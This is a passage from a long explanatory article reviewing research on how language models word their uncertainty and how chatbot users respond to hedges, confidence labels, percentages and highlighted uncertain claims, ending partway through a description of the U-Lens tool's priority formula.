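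The values from Duan and colleagues can't show which of these faults GPT-4o has, because they compare its words with the truth, not with its confidence. A model that is 85% confident but wrong still expresses its confidence faithfully when it writes "very likely". To test for a stable link between words and confidence, researchers have to measure the confidence separately.

### What a model's own hedges stand for

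Liu and Cohan did this with a measure they call marker internal confidence. It takes four steps:

1. The model answers a set of questions, with instructions to use at most one hedge per sentence when it is uncertain.
2. A second model picks out the hedge in each sentence. The researchers keep only hedges that occur at least ten times, and count the absence of a hedge as a category of its own.
3. The model answers each question again several times. Its confidence in a sentence is 1 minus the share of new answers that contradict it.
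4. The researchers average the confidence over all the sentences that contain a given hedge.

In symbols, for a hedge *E* that occurs in *S* sentences,

MIC(*E*) = (1/*S*) × Σ confidence in each sentence containing *E*

Suppose a model writes "possibly" in three sentences and then generates ten new answers. Two of them contradict the first sentence, five the second and eight the third. The model's confidence in the sentences is therefore 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, so "possibly" stands for 0.5. Only the second sentence has that confidence, and the three differ from it by 0.2 on average. Liu and Cohan measured this kind of difference on new sentences and found errors of 0.08 to 0.29.

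A model can have small errors without choosing its hedges well. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors of the 13 models, but its hedges all stood for nearly the same confidence. The standard deviation of their values was only 8% of the mean, so knowing which hedge it used would barely help anyone predict its confidence. For the other models, this figure ranged from 8% to 29%. At 20%, if a model's hedges stood for 70% confidence on average, a typical hedge would be only about 14 points from that average.

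The order of the hedges seemed more stable, but much of this stability came from the unhedged sentences, which usually ranked at the top. For most models, the rank correlation between one set of questions and another was 0.68 or higher, where 1 means the same order. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Users of models like these can learn something from whether a sentence is hedged, but little from which hedge it uses.

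The same hedge also tended to express more confidence on question sets where the model was more accurate. When a user moves from an easy subject to a hard one, "possibly" may therefore express less confidence than it did before.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

Users can also ask a chatbot directly how confident it is. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested what the reply measures. Kumaran had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer. He then showed each model its answer again and let it choose whether to pass it on to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know".

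He then calculated two AUCs from the same ratings. The first measured how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, and the second measured how well they separated answers the model kept from those it withdrew. The second AUC was higher by an average of 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format.

This could have an innocent explanation. A model might give each answer an honest but imprecise rating of how likely it is to be right, and withdraw every answer rated below some cut-off. Its ratings would then predict which answers it withdraws better than they predict which answers are correct, because it used the ratings to decide.

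Kumaran tested this explanation on four models whose token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well. He removed from the confidence ratings whatever the token probabilities could predict. If the ratings were only an imprecise estimate of correctness, the remainder should have been noise. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, with a median AUC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness at about chance, with a median AUC of 0.49.

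The decision whether to withdraw an answer seems to form early. Kumaran examined Gemma 4's internal activity just after it had answered, before it was told that it could withdraw the answer. From that activity, he could predict its later decision with an AUC of about 0.94, but he could predict whether the answer was correct with an AUC of only about 0.66.

A chatbot's "85% confident" may therefore be a better indicator of whether the model would stand by its answer than of whether the answer is right. The ratings were still somewhat predictive of correctness, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.77. The models rated their confidence separately from giving their answers, so the result may not apply to a "possibly" within an answer.

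Hedges within answers may indicate a model's confidence better than numbers do. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 80 models and found that confidence inferred from a model's wording had better calibration and discrimination than either the numbers the model stated or its token probabilities. This can be reconciled with Liu and Cohan's result if most of the information lies in whether the model hedges at all. Wording could then be a useful signal overall even though "possibly" and "likely" are nearly interchangeable.

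### Prompts that make wording more faithful

The best-known attempt to repair the wording is MetaFaith, which relies on instructions alone. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, a team that also included Cohan, first scored the faithfulness of 16 models on ten sets of questions. For each answer,

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

where the average is over the claims in the answer. Decisiveness is how certain a claim sounds, from 0 to 1. A language model rated it, and its ratings had a correlation of about 0.67 with people's. The researchers measured confidence by comparing each claim with 20 new answers. If a model is 40% confident in a claim and states it plainly, the decisiveness is 1 and the score is 0.4. If it uses a hedge with a decisiveness of 0.5, the score is 0.9.

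The overall score gives equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model that is usually confident can't do well just by always sounding sure. A model that never hedged would score 0.5. Without special instructions, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and many of their answers contained no hedges.

MetaFaith has a language model write instructions for the chatbot. In the most successful version, the instructions describe the chatbot as good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. The table shows the scores on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The middle column is for instructions with the examples but without the description. GPT-4o and Claude each wrote instructions, and the table gives the better of the two results.

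| | Simple request to express uncertainty | Examples of hedges only | MetaFaith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

More than half of the improvement came from the examples. The models seem to have lacked a range of hedges, or permission to use them, at least as much as they lacked insight into their own confidence.

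A model can also score well without matching its wording to its confidence. Suppose it gave every claim a decisiveness of exactly 0.5, whatever its confidence. If all levels of confidence were weighted equally, the average gap between decisiveness and confidence would be 0.25, so the model would score 0.75. That is as high as any score in the table, although users could learn nothing about the model's confidence from its wording. An increase from 0.57 to 0.75 could therefore mean that a model has learned to match its wording to its confidence, or only that it now sounds less certain about everything.

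Liu and Cohan's later work gives some reason to suspect the second. When they gave four models the same kind of instructions, the models' hedges became harder to tell apart by confidence. The standard deviation of the hedges' values fell from 22% to 15% of the mean for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 29% to 13% for Llama 3.1 8B.

When people compared answers written with MetaFaith to answers written after a simple request for uncertainty, they preferred the MetaFaith answers 83% of the time. That preference doesn't show that the more careful wording helped them tell which answers were right.

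### What copying people leaves out

Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should learn more from how people express doubt, and that current methods copy only a small part of it. Of the 53 papers they reviewed, 61% had models express uncertainty in numbers, and only 19% had them work hedges naturally into the answer.

The most important thing models lack is consistency. People differ in what they mean by "probably", but each person tends to use it in much the same way from one conversation to the next, so their friends and colleagues can learn what it means. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions while giving them different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. In a neutral setting, most of the models expressed uncertainty either in words or in numbers, or not at all. When given the role of a citizen addressing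 a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both words and numbers.

The models answered the same questions in every role, so they should have been about equally likely to know the answers each time. But their hedges and percentages matched their accuracy much better in some roles than in others. In the worst cases, the calibration error of the percentages reached 44%, and models hedged right answers more than wrong ones.

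Copying people more closely could make chatbots' hedges even harder to interpret, because people also hedge out of politeness, especially to someone of higher status. A listener who knows both parties can allow for that, but a chatbot user can't easily tell whether "you might want to check this" reflects doubt about the answer or politeness learned from the training text. Models therefore need to use uncertainty words as consistently as a single careful speaker would, without hedging to be polite.

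Ulmer and colleagues also want models to explain why they are uncertain. A reason such as "two encyclopedias give different dates" would show the user which part of an answer is in doubt and where to check it. But it has to be the model's actual reason, unlike the invented argument about the colliding carts in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

They also propose adapting the wording to the user, since people with different attitudes to risk will act differently on the same hedge. This is harder to reconcile with consistency. If a chatbot uses "probably" to mean 60% with one user and 80% with another, people can no longer tell each other what its hedges mean.

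### Guessing is a separate problem

A model that doubts an answer can also decline to give one. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they answer anyway. What it calls the hallucination rate is, in effect,

wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions the model declined)

The rate doesn't show how often a model's answers are wrong, because it leaves out the questions the model gets right. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, answers 6 wrongly and declines 4. Its rate is 60% (6 of 10), but only about 6% of its answers are wrong (6 of 96). Another model answers 50 correctly, answers 6 wrongly and declines 44. Its rate is 12% (6 of 50), but about 11% of its answers are wrong (6 of 56).

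The rate also doesn't show whether the wording is faithful, because it depends on whether the model answers, not on how it words the answer. Ulmer and colleagues mention a test from March 2025 in which journalists asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT got 67% wrong, never declined and hedged only 7.5% of its answers. Because it never declined, its rate by this formula would be 100%. The rate would be the same if ChatGPT had introduced every wrong answer with "I'm not sure, but", although users would have been much better informed.

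A model that rarely guesses can still be unfaithful, meaning that its wording doesn't match its confidence. This happens if it declines to answer the questions it is least confident about and words all its other answers alike, whether its confidence is 60% or 99%. Users therefore can't judge from a low guessing rate whether to believe a model's hedges.

### When paying attention makes things worse

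In a faithful system, a hedge such as "possibly" reflects the model's confidence in the particular answer, but in current systems it may partly reflect the role the model is playing or its readiness to stand by what it has written. A user who reads hedges carefully will feel well informed either way, because the word itself doesn't show what produced it.

Duan and colleagues tested what happens when someone takes models' hedges at face value. They gave each phrase its average human meaning and checked whether the resulting confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It did so better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, so hedges are usually worth some attention. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where the AUC was 0.41. Someone who took the hedges at face value there would have tended to trust wrong answers more than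 right ones, and would have done better to ignore the hedges.

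## Labels, percentages or sentences: a test with 5,151 chatbot users

A developer who doesn't trust a model's own hedges can show the model's confidence separately, as a label or a percentage under the answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, compared such displays with sentences about confidence inside the answer. They interviewed eight chatbot users, surveyed 1,000 and then ran an experiment with 5,151. Four of the six researchers worked at Meta at the time. Meta has its own chatbot and therefore had a commercial interest in the subject, though the results weren't favorable to any of the displays.

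### Four meanings of "85% confident"

The eight interviewees were aged 16 to 29, lived in the United States and used AI tools at least once a week. In March 2025, each spent an hour discussing mock-ups in which a chatbot answered a question about a medicine's side effects. The mock-ups showed the chatbot's confidence as "high" or "low", as 85% or 30%, or in a phrase such as "I can't confirm this information".

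All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood "confidence" in different ways, and several switched between meanings during the interview. Suppose a chatbot lists ten side effects and adds "85% confident". What a user does next depends on the reading:

- **The answer has an 85% chance of being right.** The user weighs a 15% risk against the harm a mistake could do, and checks the list if the harm would be serious.
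- **85% of the answer is right.** The user expects one or two of the ten side effects to be wrong and tries to find them.
- **The answer matches its source by 85%.** The user needs to ask whether the source is any good, since even a perfect match with a bad website is worth little.
- **The system has already checked the answer.** The user stops there. One interviewee said she wouldn't need to verify a very confident answer, because the chatbot had done so.

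The chance that an answer is entirely right is easy to confuse with the share of it that is right, but the two can differ widely. If each of the ten side effects has an 85% chance of being right, independently of the others, then on average 85% of the list will be right, but the chance that the whole list is right is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

Weather forecasts have the same problem. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose this meaning, but the most common choice in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens was that it would rain for 30% of the time. They attribute the confusion to forecasts that don't specify what the 30% is a share of. A chatbot could avoid this by stating that about 85 of every 100 answers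 with this mark are right.

The misreadings hardly affected when people would take an umbrella. Those who chose the meteorologists' meaning would take one at a 56% chance of rain on average, and those who thought the percentage referred to time would take one at 54%. But an umbrella is useful under either reading, whereas chatbot users who interpret "85% confident" differently will check different things, or nothing at all. Users may not learn the right meaning from experience. People who had lived with percentage forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to understand them (a correlation of 0.2).

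Most of Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. Others found percentages vague because nobody had explained how the chatbot arrived at them. One said that for a question about his own health he would want the number to be 100%, which a truthful system could rarely give. Participants in earlier workshops, described in *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025), had asked for percentages or ratings such as high, medium and low.

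### How people say they check answers

The survey, in May 2025, covered 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 39 said they never checked its answers and 14 said they always did. The rest checked some of the time. Most often they looked for more information online, read the chatbot's sources or looked at what other people had said online. The least common methods were asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots.

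People probably overstate how much they check chatbots' answers. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study opened the linked sources far less often than they said they relied on them. People who sometimes check may also skip answers that sound confident. In *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 people in the US and UK by the security company F-Secure, 35.5% of users said they rarely or never checked confident-sounding answers.

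Few people ask a chatbot how confident it is, but many say they want to know when its confidence is low. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 79% rated this as important for health advice, 77% for legal matters and 72% for financial planning, compared with 59% for everyday questions and 42% for games and entertainment. Most people may not think to ask, or they may doubt that the reply would be worth much. Kumaran's finding that such replies track how likely a model is to stick to its answer gives them some reason for doubt.

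### One screenshot and six displays

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues recruited another 5,151 US adults for the experiment, all of whom used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one question and one answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was how to care for a snake plant, how fast a 2 kg block accelerates under a force of 4 newtons, or what dose of labetalol to take for high blood pressure. The survey had suggested that these topics would be of low, medium and high importance, respectively.

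Half of the versions gave a wrong answer. The wrong gardening advice was to water the plant every day and put it in direct sunlight. The wrong physics answer multiplied the force by the mass instead of dividing, and the wrong medical answer recommended five times the usual starting dose. The answer came with one of six displays:

- nothing
- a small label with high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent chat bubble
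- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing the sources
- source icons together with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. The exchange had 60 versions, with about 86 people for each.

Participants rated how accurate the answer was, whether the chatbot gave them enough information to judge that, how much they would trust the chatbot, and their overall impression of it. After learning whether the answer was right, they rated their trust and impression again, and how likely they were to use or recommend the chatbot.

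The sentences differed from the labels in content as well as form. "High confidence" describes the system, but the high-confidence sentence about the snake plant described agreement among plant experts. The low-confidence sentence about the block was "There may be disagreement in the math world, though". Like Kim and colleagues' impersonal hedges, this wording places the doubt outside the system, which is misleading for a school physics problem. The low-confidence sentences about gardening and physics also included advice to double-check. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends such practical suggestions whenever possible, but the labels and percentages had none. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of giving the same message as a sentence rather than a label or percentage.

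### What the displays changed

The table shows how much of the variation in people's ratings each factor accounted for, after setting aside what the other factors explained (partial eta squared). A dash means the factor had no significant effect.

| | Type of display | Right or wrong answer | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before learning the truth** | | | |
| Accuracy of the answer | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
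| Enough information to judge it | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Trust | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Overall impression | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| **After learning the truth** | | | |
| Trust | – | 48.5% | 0.5% |
| Overall impression | – | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Intention to use | – | 39.2% | – |
| Willingness to recommend | – | 35.6% | 0.2% |

The type of display never accounted for more than 0.4% of the variation, and Warren and colleagues report no significant difference between any display and the answer without one, which roughly 520 people saw. With groups of this size, the study could detect a change in the accuracy rating of about 0.14 points on the five-point scale. It could have missed smaller effects, but much larger ones are unlikely.

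A few displays differed from each other. Labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages, by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations respectively. Labels also made a better impression than the same words in a bubble, by 0.13 standard deviations. The lower trust with percentages is surprising after the interviews, but people may take "high confidence" to mean more than 85%, or "low confidence" to mean more than 30%. More trust also doesn't make a display better when half the answers are wrong.

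Sentences with source icons did better on only one measure. People who saw them were more satisfied that they had enough information to judge the answer, with an average of 3.50 compared with 3.34 for the bubble. The icons may explain this result, since the researchers report no significant difference between icons with a sentence and icons alone. No group saw only the sentences, so the study can't show what they contribute by themselves.

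All these comparisons also average over high and low confidence. A display that raised trust when it showed high confidence and lowered it when it showed low confidence could have an average effect of zero and still be very useful. The comparison between high and low confidence therefore matters more for uncertainty awareness.

People rated high-confidence answers as only slightly more accurate than low-confidence answers, with averages of 3.77 and 3.62. Both averages lie between "partially accurate" and "mostly accurate", although someone who took 30% confidence at face value should have rated the answer much lower. The gap did not differ significantly between labels, bubbles, percentages and sentences, so there is no sign that any of them conveys confidence better than the others.

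Within the groups that saw a confidence level, the gap between right and wrong answers was about the same size, 3.77 against 3.62. That gap corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55, only slightly better than chance.

High confidence raised the ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, so the effect of better placement can be estimated. If every right answer had shown high confidence and every wrong one low confidence, the rating gap between high and low confidence would have added to the gap between right and wrong answers, for an AUC of about 0.59. With the opposite placement, the two gaps would have cancelled out, for an AUC of 0.50. A user who simply believed the displays would have reached a perfect AUC of 1 with the ideal placement, but these participants gave the displays so little weight that it would have helped them little.

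Wording had a larger effect in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The gap in participants' confidence between plain answers and those with first-person hedges was about three times the gap between answers expressing high and low confidence in this test. Kim's participants saw hedged and plain answers side by side, so they could compare the two. A person who sees a single "30%" or "low confidence" doesn't know whether the chatbot attaches it to every answer.

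The design of an experiment can also make an effect look larger than it is. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an AI system's stated certainty accounted for 12% of the variation in people's confidence in their own decisions, while the type of explanation made no difference. But average confidence rose only from about 5.63 to 5.88 on a seven-point scale, about as small a shift, relative to the scale, as in Warren and colleagues' experiment. The percentage was higher because the analysis compared each person's ratings with that same person's other ratings, which removes the differences between people.

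### Why the truth outweighed the display

Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer had a significant effect on any rating. The difference in trust between right and wrong answers grew from 0.08 standard deviations to 1.94.

This is mostly to be expected. A confidence display helps people estimate whether an answer is right, and someone who already knows doesn't need the estimate. People could still have used the display to judge the chatbot's honesty, since a wrong answer marked "30%" is more forgivable than one marked "85%". But one answer is very weak evidence of honesty, because even a perfectly calibrated system gets 15% of its "85%" answers wrong. The questions also drew attention to the outcome by asking for people's final impression "knowing that" the answer was right or wrong.

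Outside the experiment, users often never learn the correct answer, so the display's small initial effect may be its only one. The fact that this effect disappeared after the reveal doesn't show that the display is harmless or useless.

Warren and colleagues also looked at whether a wrong answer reduces trust more when the chatbot was confident. One interviewee had predicted that a confident error would make him "very mad" and that he would probably stop using AI. In the experiment, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high confidence and 0.41 after low confidence, with right and wrong answers combined. The researchers conclude that a confident error reduces trust more than an unconfident right answer, and suggest that developers err on the side of low confidence.

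Their comparison doesn't support that advice well. Trust rose when an answer turned out to be right and fell when it turned out to be wrong, so a confident error would look worse than an unconfident right answer even if confidence had no effect. It would be fairer to compare confident errors with unconfident ones. The larger fall after high confidence also has a simpler explanation. If a high-confidence display first raises trust a little, and everyone ends up at the same level after learning the truth, trust will fall further among people who saw that display. This explanation doesn't predict that the effect of confidence would depend on whether the answer was right. It did, but that dependence accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation.

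Repeated confident errors have a clearer effect. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people bet up to 10 cents on whether an AI's answers were right, over 60 rounds with feedback. The questions were invented, so people could judge each answer only by the confidence percentage shown with it. After ten ordinary rounds, some participants saw five wrong answers with confidence of at least 70%. From then on they bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for people who saw no such errors, and they correctly judged whether the AI was right 78% of the time instead of 89%. When the researchers showed only one confident error, the drop in bets was about a third as large and not statistically significant. An experiment with a single exchange is therefore poorly suited to detecting this effect.

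A developer who deliberately understates a chatbot's confidence may do nearly as much harm as one who overstates it. In the same betting game, people who saw five right answers given with confidence of 40% or less lowered their bets less than people who saw confident errors. But they then earned 4.2 cents per round, hardly more than the 4.0 cents earned after confident errors, while people who saw neither earned 5.2 cents. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), most participants who had support for calibrating their trust noticed when an AI's confidence was too high or too low. Participants with this support trusted its confidence scores less than those without it, by 0.74 points if the AI was overconfident and 0.65 if it was underconfident.

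### Why medical answers met more doubt

Before learning the truth, participants trusted the medical answers less than the gardening answers (by 0.25 standard deviations) and the physics answers (by 0.15). They also rated the medical answers as less accurate. Warren and colleagues suggest that people rely on intuition when the stakes are high, and so give the display less weight.

People may well be warier about a drug than about a house plant, but there are other possible reasons. Each topic had only one question. Many people have kept a plant or learned some physics at school, but few know the dose of labetalol, so participants may have rated that answer lower because they couldn't judge it. Every medical answer, even one marked "high confidence", also ended by telling people to consult a healthcare professional, which readers could take as a hedge.

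Warren and colleagues write that confidence indicators seemed less effective for medical topics, but the effect of high versus low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics. The experiment shows that people started with less trust in the answer to the medical question. It does not show that they paid less attention to the chatbot's confidence on that question, or that they paid more, even though 79% of the people surveyed had called such information important for health.

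### From one exchange to a conversation

The large sample makes it unlikely that any of these displays strongly changes an ordinary user's first impression of one answer. The test is weaker evidence about people who use a chatbot for something they need, because participants had not asked the question, had nothing to lose by misjudging the answer, and could not open the sources or the "Learn more" link next to some of the labels.

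The researchers also didn't measure whether people checked answers elsewhere, which was what interviewees most wanted confidence information for. Several said it would help them decide whether to look something up or, as one put it, "how much research I should put in myself". A "low confidence" label could send many people to another source while hardly changing their rating of the answer on a five-point scale. Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges did lead to more web searches. But *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which compared people's answers before and after they saw advice from a language model, found that three measures against overreliance reduced it without generally making reliance more appropriate.

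In a longer conversation, users could compare labels and see whether the chatbot's confidence varies. They could also get used to the labels and stop noticing them. The experiment can't show which would happen, or whether the weak effect of high and low confidence would grow or fade.

An experiment with repeated use suggests that wording can still matter after people have seen a tool's results. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, gave 51 drivers for apps such as Uber and DoorDash an AI tool that recommended working hours and estimated their earnings. The drivers' trust depended on how accurate they found the estimates, much as trust in Warren and colleagues' experiment depended on whether the answer was right. But hedged wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low. The hedge was mild, replacing what "you will earn" with what a driver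 following the schedule would earn on average. This may have made a bad week easier to accept as bad luck.

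## Saying which part of a long answer is uncertain

Most of the experiments so far asked people to judge an answer as a whole. But a chatbot's answer usually makes several claims, and the model may be confident in all but one of them. Suppose someone asks about the Eddystone lighthouses and gets this answer:

"Henry Winstanley built the first lighthouse on the Eddystone Rocks. A storm destroyed it in 1703. John Rudyard built the second, which burned down in 1755."

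The answer makes six claims about who built each lighthouse, what destroyed it, and when. Suppose the model is 98% confident in five of them but 60% confident in the year of the fire. If the answer began with "I'm not sure, but", a careful user would have to check all six claims, whereas ending it with "which burned down, possibly in 1755" would leave only the year to check.

A percentage for the whole answer is no better. If the claims are independent, the chance that all six are right is 0.98⁵ × 0.60, or about 54%, which casts doubt on five claims that are almost certainly right. The average confidence per claim is about 92%, which doesn't show that one of them is doubtful. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) gives a real example of a response where a drop in confidence is clear in one part but less visible in the average.

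Long answers can contain many claims and many errors. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) used eight ChatGPT biographies of little-known people. The biographies averaged 34 factual claims each, and 43% of the claims were wrong.

### Marking the answer, its steps or its words

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested whether showing people more precisely where an answer is uncertain helps them. The 192 participants were US residents without medical jobs, nearly all with a university degree. They answered eight yes-or-no medical questions modelled on Kim and colleagues', including the ones about spironolactone and Ocella. GPT-4o mini had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants could open the sources listed under each answer or search the web in a panel beside it.

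Everyone saw the same text. One group of 48 saw no uncertainty information, and three other groups of 48 saw it at different levels of detail:

- For the whole answer, the researchers asked the model how uncertain it was, from 0% to 100%. Participants saw the number with a bar that was partly red.
- For the reasoning steps, the model split its answer into a main claim and arguments for or against it, and rated its uncertainty about each. The researchers then adjusted these ratings with a published method. Participants saw a diagram with a box for each claim or argument.
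- For single words, the researchers used the probabilities of the model's tokens. Participants saw the more uncertain words in darker red and could set a threshold below which the shading disappeared.

The formula for a word was

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability of its tokens)

If a word consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its uncertainty is 1 − (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8)^(1/3), or about 29%. This measures the model's confidence in the word, which can differ from its confidence in the fact. A model equally likely to write "large" or "big" would show high uncertainty about either word, even though no fact is in doubt.

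In this table, an asterisk marks a significant difference from the group without uncertainty information. The researchers did not report whether the differences in the second and third rows were significant.

| | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
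| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |

Marking single words made people agree with the AI more often, by about 6 percentage points both when it was right and when it was wrong. Because half the answers were wrong, accuracy stayed the same. With a system that is right nine times out of ten, the same shift would raise accuracy by about 5 points, but only because people would accept more answers, whether right or wrong.

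Marking the reasoning steps did not change agreement, but it reduced checking. The figure for opening links fell from 0.56 to 0.32 per question, and the figure for web searches from 0.34 to 0.25. The researchers describe these figures as probabilities, but one margin of error for link clicks extends above 100%, so they may be average counts. People in this group also said they had based their answer on the AI for 74.3% of questions, compared with 67.5%.

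People were less confident in their own answers when they saw uncertainty about the chatbot's whole answer or its steps. This was probably an improvement, since people who saw no uncertainty rated their confidence at 4.25 out of 5 but got a third of the questions wrong.

### Why accuracy did not improve

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the displays didn't improve accuracy because models are often overconfident, but the whole-answer scores don't fit that explanation well. The stated uncertainty was 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% for the four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% for three of the four right ones. The wrong answer had the higher uncertainty in 11 of the 12 possible pairings of these wrong and right answers. On a yes-or-no question, 87% uncertainty implies that the opposite answer is probably right, so a user who took the number literally could have reversed the AI's answer without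 looking anything up.

Participants apparently didn't read the scores this way. Those who saw them accepted right answers 21 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 31 points for people who saw no scores. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the scores helped. Several participants complained that they didn't know where the uncertainty values came from. Some answers were also worded without any doubt. The one about spironolactone stated that the FDA had approved the drug for acne, so people had to decide whether to trust the confident wording or the red bar.

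The researchers' other explanation is that the questions were too hard. One participant reported searching carefully and feeling very confident but got only half of them right. But Kim and colleagues' participants without AI answered 74.2% of a similar set correctly, mostly by searching, so the answers could be found. One source listed under the spironolactone answer had "off-label use" (use that the FDA has not approved) in its title.

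Villavicencio and colleagues propose that marking words raised agreement because a few red words made the rest of the text look safe. One participant wanted to double-check when many words were red, which suggests that a mostly unmarked answer would have worried them less. The highlighting may also have made the answers more convincing. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged answers to arithmetic and reading questions. The answers used coloured highlights to mark the facts that supported their reasoning. The students recognised 84% of right answers but only 55% of wrong ones, and the researchers concluded that highlights tend to make people believe an answer. Red shading may not have the same effect, because it marks doubt instead of support.

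The finding about agreement could also be due to chance. The researchers compared each of three displays with no display on about ten measures, and among 30 comparisons, one or two would reach significance by chance alone. The finding is therefore weak evidence that word-level marking is harmful, but it is a reason to test such marking again.

The researchers suggest that people checked less because they treated the diagram of reasoning steps as a check in itself. In the final survey, twelve people who saw the diagram explained why they had not verified answers, compared with five who saw whole-answer scores and four who saw marked words. Some of them said they trusted the AI or that the tool had summarised everything they needed. The diagram may have looked like an independent review because it listed arguments on both sides, although the same model had written and rated them all.

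The researchers also argue that the diagram increased confidence in the AI, but their figures are inconsistent. The group that saw the diagram had the lowest confidence in the AI in the main analysis (3.44) but the highest in a later analysis (3.52). The separate averages for right and wrong answers fit the main analysis.

### Separating the level of detail from the display

The three displays differed not only in level of detail but also in where the uncertainty came from (a single rating, a set of adjusted ratings or token probabilities) and how people saw it (as a bar, a diagram or shading). Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level needs its own method in practice, and that using one method for all would have been artificial. But the experiment therefore compared three complete designs. The diagram, for example, might have reduced checking because of its format rather than its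 level of detail.

*Highlight All the Phrases* compares marking uncertainty on phrases with marking it on single terms, in two experiments with 104 IBM employees each. Both kinds of marking appeared in three styles: colour on everything, colour only on doubtful parts, and numerical scores with coloured underlining. In the first experiment, people trusted the system more when terms were marked (3.54 out of 7, compared with 3.25 for phrases). In the second, they trusted it more when phrases were marked (3.53 compared with 3.15) and found the answer easier to check (4.71 compared with 4.08).

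Marking individual terms also had mixed effects on how easy people found the answer to check. Compared with an unmarked answer, two of the three marking styles made checking easier in the first experiment, but two made it harder in the second. The researchers think the number of marks may explain the difference, since the answer in the first experiment had 10 marked terms and the two in the second had 17 and 39. Marking individual terms may therefore help in a short answer but get in the way in a long one.

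Participants only gave ratings, so these experiments can't show whether either level helped people spot errors. The trust ratings are also hard to interpret. Trust rose among people who had initially thought the answer inaccurate and fell among the few who had thought it accurate. Their trust may have become better calibrated, but people who start with extreme ratings tend to give more moderate ones the next time anyway.

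### U-Lens: a list of what to check

A user with limited time needs to know which doubtful claims to check first and how. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) began *U-Lens* by watching 12 young adults, all daily users of language models, read long answers about people, historical events and science. The participants highlighted whatever seemed uncertain and explained why.

The readers doubted single dates, whole sentences, unfamiliar passages and the links between statements. One asked how something observed in 1054 could have been "first detected" in 1968. Marking either date alone as uncertain would not have shown this conflict. Precise dates and names made readers suspicious, as did vague wording and dense detail. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident, but their participants weren't looking for doubtful passages.

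Participants would look up a name or date themselves but ask the chatbot to clarify a vague sentence. They left some doubts unresolved because the points didn't matter enough. They wanted to see the most doubtful parts first, with further details only on request.

Mei and colleagues built a tool around these habits. It works in five steps:

1. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, writes the answer, and the tool records the token probabilities.
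2. Grammar rules and a language model pick out possible targets for checking, from single words to passages, as well as statements that may not fit together.
3. A statistical model estimates the probability that each word, sentence or passage is factually supported. For statements that may conflict, the tool uses the language model's confidence that there is a real tension between them.
4. The tool lists the targets with the most doubtful at the top. Users can hide those below a threshold.
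5. Selecting a target opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it.

The priority score in the third step is

priority = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

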